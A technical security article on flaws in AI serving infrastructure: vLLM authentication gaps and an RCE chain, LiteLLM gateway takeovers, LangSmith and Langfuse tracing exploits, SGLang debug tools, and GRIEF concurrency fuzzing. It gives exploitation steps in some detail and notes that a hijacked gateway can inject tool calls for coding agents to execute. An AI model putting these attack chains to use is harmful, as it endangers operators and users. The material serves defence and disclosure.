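### What BadHost did to vLLM's key check

vLLM's check had a simple rule. If the path began with /v1 and the caller had no valid key, the server refused the request, and it let everything else through. An attacker could therefore request a /v1 path, alter the Host header so that the joined address had any other path, and use the model without a key. vLLM's developers gave this its own number, CVE-2026-48746, and fixed it in version 0.22.0. Their advisory, which CIRCL reprints, says that servers behind a web server that follows the standards, such as nginx, were not affected.

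NixOS, a Linux distribution that tracks flaws in the software it packages, lists BadHost with a severity score of 9.1. For many operators the practical effect was smaller than this score suggests, because anyone who could connect directly to vLLM could already run the same model without a key through /invocations. BadHost mattered more where a proxy forwarded only the /v1 paths but passed on malformed Host headers, because the key was then the only remaining barrier. BadHost also gave access to functions that exist only under /v1, including one for loading adapters if the operator had enabled it.

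### The dispute over severity

| Advisory | Score | What it rates |
|---|---|---|
| Starlette | 6.5 | An incorrect path in a library |
| X41 D-Sec | 7.0 | The library, with the harm counted in programs built on it |
| vLLM | 9.1 | Use of the model without a key |
| LiteLLM | 10 | Access to a gateway's management functions |

OSTIF says Starlette's score severely understates the harm to other projects. SecWest agrees, and reports that the discoverers consider the flaw critical. X41 D-Sec's own advisory rates it only "High". The advisory uses CVSS version 4, which can record harm to other systems separately from harm to the flawed component. X41 D-Sec entered no harm to Starlette itself and high harm to the confidentiality and integrity of other systems. It also recorded that an attack needs certain conditions, presumably because the application must use the joined address in a security decision.

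LiteLLM's advisory shows that a severity score alone doesn't indicate how many deployments are exposed. The gateway used the joined address to decide whether a caller could reach its management functions, so an attacker with no account might have gained access to them. GitLab's *LiteLLM* (2026) records the maximum severity score of 10 for this flaw, but also includes the sentence "Most deployments are not affected." The developers explain that a content delivery network, a load balancer that sorts requests by host name, or a reverse proxy with a list of permitted names would block the attack. They fixed the flaw in version 1.84.0.

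The advisory gives no figures to support "most". SecWest objects that researchers often run such servers without a proxy on lab networks and workstations. OSTIF says it published its longer account partly because people kept finding vulnerable services online. Even if LiteLLM's claim is true of company deployments, many other servers could still be exposed.

On balance, a score of 6.5 is too low for people who run AI servers, because the popular projects did use the joined address in their access checks. But a 10 is right only for a gateway with nothing in front of it. An operator can check a particular server with the free scanner at BadHost's project site, or by sending a harmless request with a question mark in the Host header and seeing whether anything rejects it. Old access logs are also worth searching for slashes, question marks or hash signs in that header, since ordinary clients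 never put them there.

### What vLLM's API key protects

Even with BadHost fixed, vLLM's key covers only part of the server. vLLM decides by path whether a request needs a key, so the same function can require one at one path and not at another. The current documentation from vLLM includes these examples:

| What the caller can do | Path | Key required |
|---|---|---|
| Get an answer from the model | /v1/chat/completions | Yes |
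| Get an answer from the same model | /invocations | No |
| Rank documents | /v1/rerank | Yes |
| Rank documents | /rerank | No |
| Load an adapter, if enabled | /v1/load_lora_adapter | Yes |
| Pause the server for everyone | /pause | No |
| Cancel requests in progress | /abort_requests | No |
| Run internal commands, in development mode | /collective_rpc | No |

vLLM's earlier documentation listed only paths under /v1 as protected. It listed /inference/v1/generate, which also runs the model, as unprotected. The developers later extended protection to /v2 and /inference, and the current page adds a fourth prefix, /cohere. The list of unprotected paths has also grown, with additions that include /generative_scoring and /abort_requests.

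This happens because the check requires a key only for paths that begin with a listed prefix. Any new route outside those prefixes, including one added by a plugin, is therefore open by default. Requiring a key for every path except a short list, such as the health check, would be safer, but it would break some existing setups, which may be why the developers haven't done it. The /invocations path exists for Amazon's SageMaker platform, which checks callers itself before it contacts the model.

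vLLM can also open a second port for gRPC, a protocol that programs use to call functions on other machines. This port has no authentication or encryption. Anyone who can reach it can run the model, pause it, or in some configurations shut the engine down. The port is closed unless the operator asks for it, but it then listens on the same network address as the public web server, so an operator who opens that address to customers needs a firewall rule for the second port.

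The documentation describes these gaps and tells operators not to rely on the key alone. But the gaps aren't apparent from the option's name, `--api-key`, and someone who tests it with an ordinary chat request will see it work.

### Links that point inside the network

A caller with a valid key, or a customer of a public service, can still attack through the content of a request. LMDeploy had an SSRF flaw, CVE-2026-33626, in the way it downloaded images from links, and attackers began to exploit it soon after its disclosure. An attack takes three steps:

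1. The attacker sends an ordinary-looking question about a picture, but the link points to an address inside the operator's network.
2. The server requests that address. Other machines on the network see a connection from a trusted neighbour, so they may respond.
3. The server tries to read the response as a picture and probably fails. Even then, the error message or the delay can reveal whether anything exists at that address.

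The most valuable target is usually the cloud metadata service, at 169.254.169.254. Some internal services perform an action when they receive a request, so an attacker can do damage without seeing the response.

A list of permitted domains can fail if one of those sites redirects the server to a different address, so vLLM also lets operators stop the server from following redirects by setting `VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS` to 0. Operators who need to accept links from any site can't use such a list, but they could download media on a separate machine with no access to the internal network, or require customers to upload the files themselves.

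### From a broken image to running code

In February 2026, OSV's *vLLM has RCE In Video Processing* described an attack (CVE-2026-22778) on vLLM servers that run video models. The attack combines a flaw in error messages with one in a video decoder.

The decoder flaw was a heap overflow in the code for JPEG2000, an image format that can also appear inside videos. A malicious file could make the decoder write past the end of its allocated memory. To take control of the server this way, an attacker needs to know where code and data are in memory. Operating systems make that difficult by placing them at random positions (address space layout randomisation, or ASLR).

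When vLLM received an image that it could not read, the Python image library PIL produced an error that included the memory address of the object holding the image, and vLLM sent the full text back to the caller. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, this cut the number of possible positions from 4 billion to about eight. The leak therefore removed about 29 of the 32 bits of randomness. Because a wrong guess would typically crash the server, an attacker could not realistically try billions of positions, but could try eight.

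An attacker could exploit a flaw in vLLM by first sending a broken image to learn a memory address, and then a link to a malicious video. vLLM does not require an API key by default, and the /invocations endpoint made the attack possible even on servers that did. The flaw affected versions from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1. NVIDIA's Triton had a similar weakness, in which an error message exposed the name of a private memory region.

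### Why the repair was incomplete

vLLM's developers wrote a function, `sanitize_message`, that removes memory addresses from error text. They applied it in four places on 9 January, all in the part of the server that imitates OpenAI's interface. Six days later they added an interface compatible with Anthropic's, and its code returned the original error text. vLLM's advisory, written by the researcher Kai Aizen, traces how the omission spread:

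| Date in 2026 | Change to vLLM |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Developers add the filter to the OpenAI-style interface |
| 15 January | New Anthropic-style interface returns unfiltered errors |
| 2 March | A token-counting function repeats the pattern |
| 12 May | Live speech recognition also returns unfiltered errors |
| 26 May | Aizen finds five unfiltered places in the current code |

The server had a general error handler that applied the filter, but FastAPI calls that handler only when a function doesn't catch an error itself. The new functions caught their own errors and returned their own responses. The speech feature uses WebSocket connections, which bypass the handler.

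Aizen's finding has a score of 5.3 because an attacker would need another memory flaw to run code using the leaked address. Version 0.23.1rc0 fixed the five places. Aizen also suggested filtering every outgoing error at a single point, so that new interfaces would be protected from the start.

### Other hostile input

Some requests are dangerous only because of their size. vLLM limited uploaded audio to 25 MB but did not limit its decoded size. According to NixOS, a 25 MB file could expand to about 14.9 GB. vLLM now rejects audio longer than ten minutes. It also limits decoded audio to 256 MiB of memory, because a false sample rate can make a file appear shorter than it is.

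An invalid temperature value could also crash the process running the model in vLLM. Callers can set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and vLLM used "less than" and "greater than" comparisons to check whether it was too low or too high. Any such comparison with NaN, a special value meaning "not a number", is false, so NaN passed the check.

Parsers that look for tool calls or other structures in a model's output also handle untrusted text, because a user's prompt can influence that output.

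### Why a gateway concentrates risk

Suppose a company has twenty applications that use models from three providers. Without a gateway, each application might hold all three providers' keys, leaving sixty copies to protect. A gateway reduces this to three copies, and each application holds only a client key that the company can limit or cancel. This greatly reduces what a thief gains by breaking into one application, but a thief who breaks into the gateway gets all three providers' keys.

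A gateway also manages users and often records what they send. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* demonstrated that whoever controls the gateway can insert tool calls into a model's replies. A coding agent such as Claude Code may then run those calls on a programmer's machine, so the damage can reach computers that the gateway has no access to.

In October 2026 the security company Check Point described two flaws in LiteLLM that any user with an account could exploit. Palmer (2026) reports in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* that the flaws could lead to a complete takeover.

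The first, CVE-2026-35029, was a missing permission check. LiteLLM has an endpoint, /config/update, for changing its settings while it runs. According to PointGuard AI's *LiteLLM Proxy Misconfig Enables Remote Code Execution (CVE-2026-35029)*, LiteLLM checked that callers were logged in but not that they were administrators. An ordinary user could therefore change the settings to make LiteLLM load a Python module of their choice from cloud storage and run it.

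The second, CVE-2026-59823, was a form of SSRF. A gateway has to attach a provider's key to each request it forwards, so an attacker who can change the destination receives the key. By contrast, SSRF in an inference engine mainly gives an attacker access to the internal network.

Neither flaw is specific to AI. Christopher Jess of the security company Black Duck told Palmer that they were familiar failures of application security. Requiring an account offers limited protection, because many companies give every developer one, and accounts can be stolen. Some gateways don't even require an account. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that nearly one in ten of about 3,000 public LiteLLM servers accepted a default master key or needed no authentication.

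Sources disagree about which version fixed the missing check. PointGuard AI gives 1.83.0, while Palmer, citing Check Point, gives 1.83.9 for both flaws. The later number is safer to follow. Operators who had installed 1.84.0 to fix BadHost already had both fixes before the October reports appeared.

LiteLLM users needed to update again by December. OffSeq lists a new flaw, CVE-2026-145672, with a score of 10, that lets someone without an account read files on the gateway. The fixed versions are 1.103.10, 1.104.8, 1.105.6 and 1.106.5. Updating also carries a risk, since LiteLLM's release pipeline published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October. Attackers have also exploited a chain of flaws in the gateway.

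A gateway is still usually better than copying provider keys into every application, provided the company treats it as one of its most sensitive systems. Check Point advises removing unused accounts and testing whether the restrictions on users work. Testing those restrictions could have exposed the /config/update flaw, which let an ordinary account change the settings.

### What a reverse proxy can and can't fix

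Advisories for several of these flaws recommend a reverse proxy in front of the server. How much it helps depends on the problem:

| Problem | Effect of a reverse proxy |
|---|---|
| BadHost | Stops it if the proxy rejects or corrects malformed Host headers |
| vLLM paths that need no key | Blocks them if the proxy forwards only listed paths |
| vLLM's gRPC port | None, unless the operator also closes the port to outsiders |
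| Links to internal addresses | Little, because the request uses a permitted path |
| Malicious images and videos | Little, for the same reason |
| LiteLLM's /config/update | Can block outsiders, but administrators still need the path |

OSTIF says nginx, Apache and Cloudflare reject the BadHost demonstration by default, but advises operators to check their own configuration and separately test proxies that accept HTTP/3, a newer version of the web's protocol. Corgea's *Starlette has missing Host header validation that poisons request.url.path* adds that the application must not trust other headers that can carry a host name, such as X-Forwarded-Host, because an attacker may be able to put the false value there and leave the Host header intact.

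A proxy in front of vLLM is much safer with a list of permitted paths than with a list of forbidden ones. A company that offers only chat might forward only /v1/chat/completions, so that customers can't reach any open paths that a new version of vLLM adds. The proxy can also check the body of a request, including how many answers it asks for. By default, vLLM lets a caller request up to 16,384 separate answers to one prompt, and the documentation suggests a limit of 64 or 128 for public servers.

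A proxy can't easily check the contents of an image, and it doesn't inspect what the server downloads from a link. Addressing those problems requires up-to-date decoders, a list of permitted domains and limits on outgoing connections.

None of this helps if people can bypass the proxy. vLLM might sit behind nginx for public traffic but still accept direct connections from every laptop on the office network. The engine should accept connections only from the proxy. If both run on the same machine, an operator can have the engine listen only on localhost. If they run on different machines, a firewall rule can block connections from anywhere but the proxy.

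## Code reviews of monitoring and tracing tools

Even a proxy that forwards only one path passes on whatever text customers put in their requests, and most operators keep some record of it. They need the record to find out why an answer was slow or wrong, and whether someone has broken in. The software that keeps it handles the same untrusted input as the engine. It can run in three places:

| Place | Examples | What it can read | What an attacker gains |
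|---|---|---|---|
| Library inside the program that handles requests | LangSmith's client library, OpenTelemetry | Prompts, answers, tool results and anything else in the process | Traces, and files that the process can open |
| Agent on the host | Log forwarder, GPU metric exporter | Logs of many programs, or hardware measurements | With a log forwarder, often the whole machine |
| Separate trace server | Langfuse, MLflow, LangSmith's website | Traces from every application that reports to it | Many users' conversations at once |

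A log forwarder often runs as root to read every program's logs, so a flaw in one could do more damage than a flaw in the engine. Security scanners can also have wide access, and attackers have already compromised one, Trivy. A GPU exporter mostly publishes temperatures and memory use, which reveal little except how busy the service is. None of the flaws below is in a host agent, but that reflects the choice of examples and isn't evidence that host agents are safer.

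### A header that chose where traces went

LangSmith, from the company LangChain, stores and displays traces. Its client library runs inside the customer's application and records prompts, answers and tool calls.

Suppose a support assistant consists of two services. The first receives a customer's question, and the second looks up the order and calls a model. To join both halves into one trace, the first service adds tracing headers to its message, and the library in the second service reads them. One of these headers, `baggage`, could list replicas, which are extra places to send a copy of the trace.

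The library accepted this list from anyone. OSV's *LangSmith Client SDK Affected by Server-Side Request Forgery via Tracing Header Injection* (2026) traces the header through the code:

1. The attacker sends a request whose `baggage` header names a replica. The replica's `api_url` field contains the address of the attacker's server.
2. The application passes the headers to a function called `from_headers()`, either directly or through LangSmith's `TracingMiddleware`. The function stores the address without checking it.
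3. The application handles the request, and the library records the inputs and outputs.
4. When the operation finishes, the functions `post()` and `patch()` send the trace to every replica, including the attacker's.

The attacker doesn't need to log in. Besides their own question and its answer, the trace shows them information the application normally hides, such as the operator's system prompt and the raw results of database searches. The header applies to a single request, so it probably doesn't expose other users' conversations. The library will also contact an internal address if the header contains one, which makes this a form of server-side request forgery (SSRF).

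The flaw, CVE-2026-25528, has a severity score of 5.8 because the advisory rates the loss of confidentiality as low. That rating seems too low for an application whose tools return much more data than the final answer shows.

NVD's *CVE-2026-25528 Detail* lists the fixed versions as 0.6.3 for Python and 0.4.6 for JavaScript. The library now keeps only permitted fields from the header, which exclude addresses and keys. Operators who can't update yet can remove the header at their proxy. CVE Reports' *The Tattletale Header* (2026) also recommends limiting outbound traffic to a list of permitted domains.

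### Headers that made a server upload its files

The fix covered the replica list, but the library also merged another field from a tracing header into the trace without checking it. This led to a second advisory in July 2026, for CVE-2026-59152, and Docker Scout's *GHSA-f4xh-w4cj-qxq8* reprints that advisory.

LangSmith traces can have attachments. An attacker could use the header to add one and name a file on the server as its source. The library's check on access to local files never took effect because it looked for a different data type from the one the decoded header produced. A background thread then opened the file and uploaded it to LangSmith.

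An attacker may be able to trigger the upload without logging in, depending on how the operator has set up tracing. The file goes to the operator's own LangSmith workspace and the attacker can't redirect it, so they need an account that can read traces there to retrieve it. For instance, a contractor with permission to view traces could obtain a password file from a production server that they had no permission to use.

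NVD's *CVE-2026-59152 Detail* lists every version before 0.8.18 as affected, so operators who updated to 0.6.3 in February had to update again. The flaw's score is 7.7. This is higher than the earlier flaw's score, even though the attacker needs an account, because the attacker can choose any file the server process can read.

Operators may have the library without knowing it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59152* lists the flaw against several container images in OpenShift AI, Red Hat's platform for running models. They include images for Llama Stack and a guardrails server, which checks prompts and answers against an operator's rules. Red Hat has deferred the fix for these images. An image can contain the library without using `TracingMiddleware`, so a listing doesn't prove that the image is exploitable.

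### How one trace could corrupt Langfuse

Langfuse is an open-source trace server. Applications send it traces over the web, and a background process called a worker converts and stores them. *Traces of RCE* (Silaghi, 2026) describes how a single trace could change the worker's behaviour for every customer who shared that worker.

OpenTelemetry labels each piece of trace data with a name such as `gen_ai.prompt.0.role`. Langfuse splits the name at the dots and builds a nested structure from the parts: a prompt list, its first entry, and that entry's role. The function that built this structure accepted any name, including one with special meaning in JavaScript, the language Langfuse uses.

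When a JavaScript program looks up a value that an object doesn't have, the language checks another object, called the prototype. Ordinary objects share one prototype, which a program can reach from any of them under the name `__proto__`. If an attacker put that name between two dots, Langfuse's function wrote the attacker's value into the shared prototype instead of the trace's own data, a flaw known as prototype pollution. Every ordinary object in the worker then appeared to have that value, unless it had its own, until the worker restarted.

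To expose other people's traces, the attacker adds a value called `public` and sets it to true. Langfuse treats a trace as private if this field is missing:

| The trace's own `public` field | Normal result | Result after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| True | Public | Public |
| False | Private | Private |
| Missing | Private | Public |

Silaghi tested this on a default installation with a single worker. A trace sent from a second project without the field became public, and Silaghi could read it without logging in. However, Silaghi requested the trace by its project and trace identifiers, which a real attacker would have to learn first. Trace identifiers are long and random, but developers don't always treat them as secrets.

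The same weakness could lead to code execution in two ways:

- **Through Amazon's monitoring service.** Langfuse can send measurements to CloudWatch, every 30 seconds by default. Amazon's library first looks for credentials, and its settings can name a program that supplies them. After the attack, the library finds the attacker's command in the prototype and runs it. This works only if the operator has turned on CloudWatch publishing.
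- **Through email notifications.** Langfuse's email library can deliver a message by starting a local program, and the attacker's settings replace that program. The timing is difficult, because corrupting the prototype too early breaks the database code that runs before the email. Silaghi therefore queued many notifications and sent the malicious trace while some were waiting for the database.

All these attacks require a project's ingestion key, the credential an application uses to submit traces. The email attack also requires a login as a project member. Someone who only chats with a model can normally choose the text in a trace but not the names of its fields. However, every application that reports to Langfuse holds an ingestion key, so an attacker who has already broken into such an application could use its key to move to a server that stores everyone's traces.

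Silaghi's team confirmed the attacks in version 3.167.4 and reported them to Langfuse on 11 April 2026. Five days later, the team verified a fix that rejects `__proto__` and two similar names and stops the code from following inherited values. Version 3.168.0 includes the fix.

### Other ways into trace servers

MLflow's tracking server, which records experiments and stores their files, had a flaw that let attackers run code without logging in. Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Tracking Server Artifact Handler Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) attributes it to file paths that the server used without proper validation. In a directory traversal, the attacker supplies a path that leads outside the intended folder. If the server writes to that path, the attacker can often replace a file that the server will later execute, although the advisory doesn't explain this step.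 The attacker's code runs under the server's account. MLflow often stores finished models too, so an intruder might be able to replace one before an inference server downloads it.

The researcher reported the flaw on 31 July 2025, and the advisory appeared on 13 February 2026. MLflow has released an update. Operators who leave a tracking server open to the internet because they assume it holds only charts should install the update promptly.

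The LangSmith account takeover, CVE-2026-25750, required the victim, not the attacker, to be logged in. LangSmith Studio, a web interface for developers, accepted a `baseUrl` value in its URL that set which server the browser contacted, and didn't check whose server it was. In the attack described by Miggo Security, which found the flaw, a logged-in victim visits a malicious website. The site opens Studio with `baseUrl` set to the attacker's server, and the victim's browser sends its credentials there. The victim doesn't type a password, so advice about fake login pages wouldn't have helped.

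According to Debian's *CVE-2026-25750*, the attacker received the victim's access token, user ID and workspace ID. The token worked for five minutes, long enough for a program to download many traces. LangSmith lets customers mask particular inputs and outputs, but traces often keep the raw details of tool calls, which could include database queries, customer records or source code.

LangChain fixed the flaw in both the cloud service and the self-hosted version in December 2025, within three weeks of the report, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Studio now contacts only servers listed as trusted in the account's settings. Cloud customers didn't have to do anything, but people who ran LangSmith themselves had to install version 0.12.71.

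A trace server can also send dangerous data back to the applications it monitors. LangSmith stores prompts, which an application can download each time it starts. *Achieving remote code execution in LangSmith Playground using unsafe template formatting* (0xn3va, November 2025) examines the page where developers test these prompts. The page accepted Jinja2 templates, the small programs that SGLang had also rendered unsafely. Unlike SGLang, LangSmith rendered them in a sandbox, but the sandbox checks only what a template does directly. A template could still load pickle data by calling a deprecated Pydantic method that the sandbox permitted on an ordinary message object.

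The attack ran code on LangSmith's servers and needed only an ordinary account. The damage was limited because the testing page ran separately from the systems with full access to customer data and didn't hold the secret those systems use to authenticate to one another.

0xn3va then stored a similar prompt in LangSmith and downloaded it with the client library, as a customer's application might. When the prompt was used, the code ran on the customer's side. Someone with a leaked LangSmith key could therefore have attacked a production application by editing its prompt. LangChain released a first fix within three days of the original report, and in December restricted which objects a stored prompt can create. Some risk remains, since GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langsmith package* includes a 2026 warning about downloading public prompts from untrusted authors.

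### Debugging tools that ship with engines

Inference engines include tools for finding errors and slow code. Operators rarely need these while serving customers, and several accept commands as well as showing information. (Ray's dashboard does too, since it can start jobs on the cluster.)

CERT/CC explains that to exploit CVE-2026-3989, the flaw in SGLang's crash-replay script, an attacker would have to persuade someone to replay a malicious file, or write one into the folder where SGLang saves its crash records. The flaw doesn't expose the server itself, and no network login is involved. But the laptop of the engineer who runs the script may hold credentials that the server doesn't.

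zwang86 (2026) proposed fixing the flaw by replacing the ordinary pickle loader with SafeUnpickler, SGLang's restricted version. But in July, CERT/CC reported that an attacker could bypass SafeUnpickler's list of forbidden functions in another part of SGLang. Engineers should therefore replay crash records on a temporary machine, even with version 0.5.10, which includes the fix.

CVE-2026-111391 is more dangerous because it affects a running server. SGLang's dumper saves a model's intermediate values to help developers find where a calculation goes wrong. Developers can send it a filter, a short expression that selects which values to save. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026), changing this filter through /dumper/configure required no login.

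SGLang evaluated the filter with `eval()`, a Python function that runs text as code. The developers had restricted what the filter could use but still allowed it to use a text-search function. Every Python function keeps a reference to the modules and variables of the file that defines it, so an attacker could follow that reference to functions the developers had meant to block. The next time the model ran, the attacker's code ran in the scheduler, the process that handles every user's requests.

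The dumper accepts commands over the network only if the operator sets `DUMPER_SERVER_PORT`. The October 2026 record lists versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22 as affected. MITRE's *CVE-2026-15971* (July 2026) seems to describe the same flaw but lists only versions up to 0.5.15. An operator who relied on the July record and moved to 0.5.16 would still have been vulnerable, so leaving the port unset is safer than relying on either range.

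If an operator set only the administrator's key, SGLang's status page, /server_info, returned API keys and details of the file holding the server's encryption key. SGLang had no patch for this when CERT/CC published its note on 30 July. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-112082* (2026) reports a denial-of-service flaw in the function that records how a model distributes work among its experts, in SGLang versions up to 0.5.19.

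vLLM's profiler measures how long each step of the computation takes. Its two web addresses, /start_profile and /stop_profile, need no API key, but they exist only if the operator starts vLLM with `--profiler-config`. The developers tell operators never to do so in production. An older guide from vLLM shows what an outsider could do with them. Saving the profile of about 100 requests to a 70-billion-parameter model took about ten minutes on an H100 GPU, and the guide recommended raising a timeout to 30 minutes so that vLLM wouldn't give up. A stranger who repeatedly started and stopped the profiler could probably slow the server badly and fill its disk.

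For deployments that split prompt reading from answer generation, AWS's *How to profile vLLM Neuron workloads* describes a proxy that forwards each profiling request to every server behind it.

### How much to record

An operator without records might never notice a takeover. Full traces would help an investigator work out what happened, but they also put prompts, customer data and secrets in one place. Miggo Security advises companies to monitor their AI systems but remove sensitive data before it reaches the monitoring tools.

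Many signs of an attack appear outside the conversation, so operators can record them without storing any prompts. BadHost leaves odd characters in a header, a reverse shell opens a new outgoing connection, and a stolen key usually causes unusual traffic.

vLLM recommends logging at the reverse proxy. This also gives the operator a record that an intruder in the engine can't easily change, provided the proxy runs on a different machine. A tracing library offers no such protection, because anyone who controls the process it runs in can stop or falsify its traces.

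Some investigations do need the text, for example to find out whose data leaked or whether a malicious document misled the model. A reasonable compromise is to log the time, client, path and size of every request, and keep the full text of only a few. If a service handles 100,000 conversations a day and keeps them all for 90 days, a thief could take 9 million, compared with 7,000 if it keeps one in a hundred for a week. But the conversation an investigator needs will usually be missing from the smaller set, so an operator might keep everything for a day or two and then delete most of it.

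Three further measures help, though each leaves gaps:

| Flaw | Redaction before export | One-way export to a fixed address | Separate credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangSmith trace header | Less data leaks | Blocks the attacker's own server | No effect |
| LangSmith file upload | Little, because the data comes from a file | None, because the upload goes to the usual address | Fewer people can retrieve the file |
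| LangSmith account takeover | Less data leaks | No effect | The thief sees fewer projects |
| Langfuse worker | Less data leaks | Can't stop the malicious trace | Helps only if projects also have separate workers |

Redaction means removing sensitive text before the application sends a trace. A program can recognise card numbers and most access keys by their format, but it will miss a medical history or a trade secret written in ordinary sentences. For sensitive applications, it's safer to leave prompts and tool results out of traces unless someone has a specific reason to record them.

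With one-way export, an application can send traces to one address but can't read them back, and a firewall blocks its other outgoing connections. This would have stopped an attacker from using the LangSmith header to send traces to their own server. But the header could contain a key as well as an address, so an attacker with a LangSmith account could perhaps have named LangSmith's usual address and received the traces in that account. Sending traces through a collector run by the operator would prevent this if only the collector held the key for the outside service and it removed any destination or key that came with the trace.

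Separate credentials limit what a thief can do with a single key. An application that only submits traces shouldn't hold a key that can read them or edit prompts, and each application should have its own key so that the operator can revoke one without disrupting the others. Even so, the Langfuse flaw let someone with a key for one project affect every project on the same worker. A company with particularly sensitive conversations should store them on a separate trace server that accepts connections only from the applications that send traces to it and the staff who read them.

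## Automated stress tests of running inference servers

Reviewers found most of the flaws described so far by reading code and following one request through it. But a busy inference server works on many requests at once, and some faults appear only when two of them overlap. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) records an example in vLLM. Operators can let clients send a prompt as an array of numbers instead of text, and vLLM turns on a PyTorch check for malformed arrays while it loads each one. The whole process shares a single on/off setting for this check, so two arrays can interfere with each other:

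1. vLLM starts loading array A, notes that the check is off, and turns it on.
2. It starts loading array B and notes that the check is on.
3. It finishes with A and puts the setting back to "off".
4. It converts B, which is malformed, without any check.

A tester who sent malformed arrays one at a time would have seen vLLM reject them all. Version 0.26.0 fixed the flaw.

Ordinary fuzzing also rarely tests how valid inputs affect one another. A conventional fuzzer changes part of an input, runs the program, and builds on the changes that produce new behaviour. This works well for finding malformed inputs that crash a program. To test interactions between valid requests, GRIEF, the fuzzer presented in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, varies whole schedules of requests.

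### Schedules as test inputs

A schedule lists what clients do and when. (The paper calls it a trace, but it has nothing to do with the traces that monitoring tools record.) A very short one might look like this:

| Time | Action | Prompt family |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Send request 1 | A |
| 3 ms | Send request 2 | B |
| 40 ms | Cancel request 1 | |
| 42 ms | Send request 3 | B |

Requests in the same family have identical text, so if two of them get different answers with randomness turned off, the server must have processed them differently. GRIEF also gives prompts from different families a common opening to control how much of the KV cache they could share.

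GRIEF creates new schedules in three ways. It can shift the times so that requests overlap differently. It can add, remove or change actions, which tests how the server cleans up after a cancelled request. It can also join pieces of several schedules, such as one that fills the cache and one that puts the server under heavy load. GRIEF is a "greybox" fuzzer because it monitors some of the server's internal activity, such as memory use and cache events. It keeps the schedules that cause strain or odd behaviour and builds new ones from them.

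### Separating faults from harmless variation

GRIEF's first stage checks for symptoms that a client could notice, such as timeouts, damaged answers or a very slow first token. These symptoms can have harmless causes, so a schedule that triggers an alarm still has to be confirmed.

In the second stage, GRIEF replays the schedule with randomness turned off. Even then, a server may not produce exactly the same text twice. It processes requests in batches, and a different batch can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. This can change which token is chosen when two have almost the same probability, but it shouldn't cause a very unlikely token to be chosen.

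GRIEF therefore finds the first position *p* where the original and replayed answers differ, and computes

Δ = Lₚ(replayed token) − Lₚ(original token)

where Lₚ is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave a token at that position during the replay. If the original token is among the *N* most likely tokens and Δ is less than a tolerance ε, GRIEF dismisses the difference as harmless. Otherwise it counts the difference as real.

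Suppose *N* is 5 and ε is 0.5, and the replay continues with "So", which had a probability of 41%. Here is what GRIEF would conclude for two possible original tokens:

| Original token | Probability in the replay | Δ | In the top five? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thus" | 39% | ln(0.41 / 0.39) = 0.05 | Yes | Harmless |
| "63" | 0.01% | ln(0.41 / 0.0001) = 8.32 | No | Real |

The rule will miss some corruption, because a corrupted answer can begin with a perfectly plausible word.

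The third stage examines the KV cache directly, if the server reports what happens to each block. This stage can detect a fault before any answer goes wrong. For instance, GRIEF might find that the server reused a block computed with one adapter for a request that needed another. GRIEF reports such a finding only if it recurs in at least two-thirds of repeated runs.

### What GRIEF found

The researchers ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each, using an H100 GPU and a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, to run many schedules quickly. They assumed an attacker with no special access who sends only valid requests.

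| Type of fault | vLLM | SGLang | Total | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or failed isolation | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The paper reports 15 suspected vulnerabilities, 10 of them confirmed, meaning that the engine's maintainers reproduced the fault and accepted it as a bug. Two have CVE numbers. The table adds up to 13 rather than 15, and the text doesn't explain the difference.

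### Wrong answers beside another user's request

The researchers studied one vLLM cache fault more closely using a larger model, Qwen3-8B, and school mathematics problems with known answers. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times alongside a normal request, and ten times alongside a request designed to trigger the fault.

In one problem, a woman receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party, and 15 from her mother, and the model must find the total. When this request ran alone, the model correctly answered 87. When it ran alongside the trigger request, the model wrote an equally fluent solution but left out the friend's 24 and answered 63 in all ten trials. The server reported no error, so a user would probably have taken this for an ordinary mistake by the model.

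Zyz3366 (2026), in *vllm-project vLLM 0.19.0 Use of Uninitialized Resource*, attributes corrupted answers to cache blocks that vLLM reuses without clearing, and warns that one user's conversation could appear word for word in another's answer. The experiment doesn't support that warning, because the wrong answer of 63 came from the victim's own numbers (48 + 15), and corrupted answers stayed identical when the researchers replaced the trigger prompt with unrelated text.

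The cache may not be at fault. GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) marks the flaw as disputed. The proposed patch didn't work, and a third party suggested that the differences could come from harmless rounding when vLLM groups requests into different batches. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) still listed the dispute in late October.

Two details make the rounding explanation plausible. First, if leftover data from the trigger request had entered the victim's computation, different trigger text would probably have produced different errors, whereas a change in the batch's shape could have the same effect whatever the text. Second, the two answers to the outfits problem first differ in a harmless choice of words, "24 times 2" in one and "24 multiplied by 2" in the other, well before the missing 24. Rounding could easily change a choice like that.

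Two facts suggest that rounding wasn't the cause. The maintainers had accepted the bug, and the answers stayed correct when a normal request ran alongside them instead of the trigger. But a normal request may not produce the same batch shapes as the trigger. The log-probability rule could help settle this, but the published examples don't include the values of Δ. Repeating the experiment with `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1`, a vLLM setting that makes results independent of batching, would also test the explanation. If the wrong answers remained, rounding wouldn't be the cause.

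Other vLLM flaws provide clearer evidence of leaks between users. NVD's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026) describes an integer overflow that made the GPU read another user's input from the same batch, so one user could receive part or all of another's result. Version 0.27.0 fixed the overflow. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3403* describes a separate flaw in which a malicious model file could cause data left in GPU memory by other users' requests to enter a computation without any warning.

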